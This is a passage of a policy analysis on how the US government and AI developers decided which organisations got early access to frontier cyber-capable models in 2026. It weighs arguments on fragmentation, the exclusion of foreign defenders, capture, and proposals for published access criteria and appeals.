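Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. The government had therefore treated two comparable models very differently within two weeks. Timing explains some of this, since officials can't limit the launch of a model that is already public. The request also did less damage than the order, because at least some defenders could use GPT-5.6 throughout, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable or Mythos 5 for two weeks.

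### The trusted partner list

On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) adds that the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House denied that it approves releases and called participation voluntary.

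If the report is right, the clearinghouse would collect software flaws and also help decide who gets the best tools for finding them. Officials could approve 20 names one at a time, or even the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing, but approving thousands of individuals this way would take too long. At one hour each, 10,000 applications would take about five person-years to review, and many applicants would still be waiting when the model went on general sale. At that scale, the government would have to approve rules for choosing partners and let someone else apply them.

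Officials finished the framework in August without settling who qualifies. Axios reported that it was unclear which organisations would become trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

That month a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the developers who had read it were the large ones. Secrecy probably also favours large applicants for trusted-partner status. A community bank has to guess what officials are looking for, whereas a national bank can send a lobbyist to ask them.

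### Defenders in other countries

Most foreign defenders had little access to restricted models even before the June directive. All of Glasswing's named launch partners in April were based in the United States. The expansion on 2 June brought in foreign organisations, but ten days later the directive barred them from Mythos 5.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government when the controls ended. Until October, Anthropic offered the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to some vetted American organisations. It isn't clear whether the government required this restriction or Anthropic chose it. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week of its GPT-5.6 preview.

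Foreign governments have had more success getting models for testing than for defence. AISI examined Mythos Preview early, and the EU can demand access to a model under the AI Act. But neither arrangement entitles a British hospital or a German water utility to use the model to defend its own network.

European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France, days after the directive. Hurel writes that they didn't discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that other countries' need for "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, was a major concern at the summit.

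Several governments and companies have begun building alternatives:

- **In Europe,** the Commission announced a package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure. A British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".
- **In Latin America and Asia,** Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, and Southeast Asia has a family of models called SEA-LION. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

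Some of these projects began before the directive, but it gave their supporters a good argument. They are unlikely to match Mythos soon at finding vulnerabilities. Chinese open-weight models are a more immediate substitute. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who expects these models to be an attractive back-up for some uses. He doubts that this will deter Washington, because no other country has comparable data centres or chip production.

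The cut-off also worked against the administration's own programme, running since July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the directive showed decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry thinks those exports need a more coherent and transparent policy to succeed (*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026).

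### Leicht's forecast of scarce access

Leicht had warned in May that something like this would happen. *Cut Off* gives three reasons why access to the best models will become scarce. Developers will hold back dangerous models and try to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on another model's answers. Computing power is limited, so serving a foreign customer may mean turning away a domestic one. And once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will eventually use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks.

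Events soon supported Leicht's first reason and part of his third. The government took control of access, but there is no public evidence that it traded Fable for a concession from another country. His argument about computing power has held up less well. He expected frontier models to keep getting more expensive, but Anthropic sharply cut the price of its Mythos models between April and November while improving them. A shortage of computing power could still lead to usage limits instead of higher prices.

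Leicht proposes that allies offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the guarantee would risk being left with a data centre it couldn't power. Such a contract would have given no legal protection in June, because the directive applied by nationality, so a French engineer using a server in France would still have lost access. The deal would have to work politically, by giving American companies a reason to lobby against the next ban.

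Microsoft offers European customers a different protection, a promise to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Going to court might help against a long ban, but Anthropic had to comply within hours, and the whole dispute lasted 18 days.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Hurel's objection is broader than Leicht's. She uses "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as such an urgent threat that a small group decides it outside ordinary politics. She accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention, and that vetting experts and releasing models in stages can be sensible. But she worries that officials and companies decide who gets access without published criteria or any recourse for those they exclude. She expects this to have three consequences.

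One problem is fragmentation, because each developer and government sets its own terms. The contrast between Fable and GPT-5.6 is good evidence of this, though Hurel's commentary doesn't mention the GPT-5.6 case. Developers' own programmes add to the problem, since a penetration tester verified by OpenAI must still apply separately to Anthropic.

Another concern is exclusion, mainly of countries other than the United States. Hurel thinks this will push them towards building their own models or adopting Chinese ones. The evidence is mixed. Foreign users of Fable lost access for less than three weeks, and they can now use its successors. Foreign defenders who wanted Mythos waited much longer. A country planning the security of its power grid may also care more about whether access will be interrupted again than about how long the last interruption was.

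Hurel considers capture the most serious risk. A company that negotiates alone with the government can't easily refuse changes to what it sells or to whom, especially if officials have already labelled it a supply-chain risk. The promises Anthropic made on 30 June fit this description, since the government had only just returned its best products. However, some of those promises continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process. Companies may also welcome the closer relationship because, as Hurel notes, being on good terms with Washington can bring contracts and an advantage over competitors.

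### The case for letting a government decide

A government knows things that developers don't. Its intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for foreign spies, or that hackers are already inside a particular power company, which should therefore get help first. Each developer sees only its own users, so someone Anthropic cuts off for an attack can apply to OpenAI the next day, but a government could warn both companies.

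The government also has responsibilities that companies lack. If hackers shut down a region's hospitals, the government has to deal with the consequences, including at hospitals that no AI company would consider valuable customers. The White House presents Gold Eagle as a way to set priorities across all critical infrastructure, which no developer is in a position to do.

The two June cases only weakly support the argument from information. The known evidence against Fable came from Amazon, and Anthropic could reproduce it without secret information. Officials may have had intelligence that they didn't reveal, but nothing public shows it. A case in which a developer wanted to admit an applicant that the government knew to be hostile would be a better example, but none has emerged from the GPT-5.6 preview.

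The argument from responsibility is stronger, but only within a country's borders. American officials answer to American voters and have little reason to consider a Kenyan bank. They may also restrict access more than is good for Americans. If a foreign volunteer can't use a model to fix widely used software, the software's American users remain vulnerable too.

### Developer, government or published standard?

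A developer can decide quickly and knows its own model and users well. But it may favour large customers, and it can reject a competitor or critic without explaining why. If one developer wrongly rejects a defender, the defender can try another, but if the government decides for every American developer, a mistaken refusal could shut the defender out of all the best models at once. Government decisions therefore need stronger safeguards than a company's.

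The developer and the government could share the decision under a published standard. The developer would apply the standard's criteria, such as whether an applicant runs essential services or maintains widely used code, and whether it protects its accounts well. The government could object to an applicant, but would have to give a reason by a deadline. Someone who worked for neither would hear appeals.

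Publishing the criteria would help spies prepare better applications, but only to a limited extent if the criteria are hard to fake. A front company can copy a security policy more easily than a ten-year record of running a hospital. Officials would also sometimes need to protect the source of their information, a problem the US government already faces with security clearances. Since 1995, it has had to explain a refusal to the applicant in as much detail as national security permits, and allow an appeal. The same rule could work for trusted partners.

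Foreign applicants need an additional check, because American officials can't easily vet a clinic in Portugal, for example. An allied government could vouch for its own defenders and withdraw its support if one misused the model. That government's political preferences would then also affect who gets access, but it is at least accountable to the people who depend on the clinic.

### Are standards too slow?

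Hurel wants developers, evaluators and governments to agree on a shared vocabulary and published criteria. She points out that "trusted partner" and "preview access" don't specify what a partner can see or do, whereas a term like AL2 does. She also wants access to follow established security principles, such as granting no more than a task requires. That principle raises the question of whether the 30 days in the executive order reflect what a cyber review needs or only what the parties would accept. Bargaining probably played a part, since Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that a May draft allowed up to 90 days.

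Hurel acknowledges that standards bodies often move more slowly than governments acting on security fears. A formal international standard can take years, while both June restrictions ended within three weeks. She therefore proposes agreeing on basic disclosure, common terms and criteria now, and leaving formal standards for later.

The summer's events suggest that the first stage needn't take long. By the time the Fable controls ended, Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

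These questions would have helped in June, but they wouldn't have settled the dispute. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only a narrow ability. It might score high on the fourth, because asking a model to fix code isn't an obscure technique. The draft doesn't specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. But the two sides could have tested the first question by running the same task on other models, which would have been more productive than arguing over an undisclosed threat.

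The draft also has the weakness that Hurel feared a shared vocabulary would have, because the named companies writing it are all American and work closely with the US government. Foreign governments and independent evaluators would need to help write the rules in order to trust them.

Speed may not be the main obstacle to publishing criteria. The White House wrote a framework in 60 days and then kept it secret. Officials could publish the parts on trusted partners now, or have NIST write public criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests. They have less reason to do so than outsiders would like, because published criteria would limit their discretion. Congress could require publication. Developers could also jointly make it a condition of taking part, which officials would find harder to punish than a refusal by one company.

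Appeals over early access would have to be decided in days rather than months to be useful. If trusted partners get a model on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 May, a hospital that applies in March and wins its appeal after 90 days will get access only after the public release. Whoever hears appeals therefore needs the staff, security clearances and criteria in place before trusted partners get the model.
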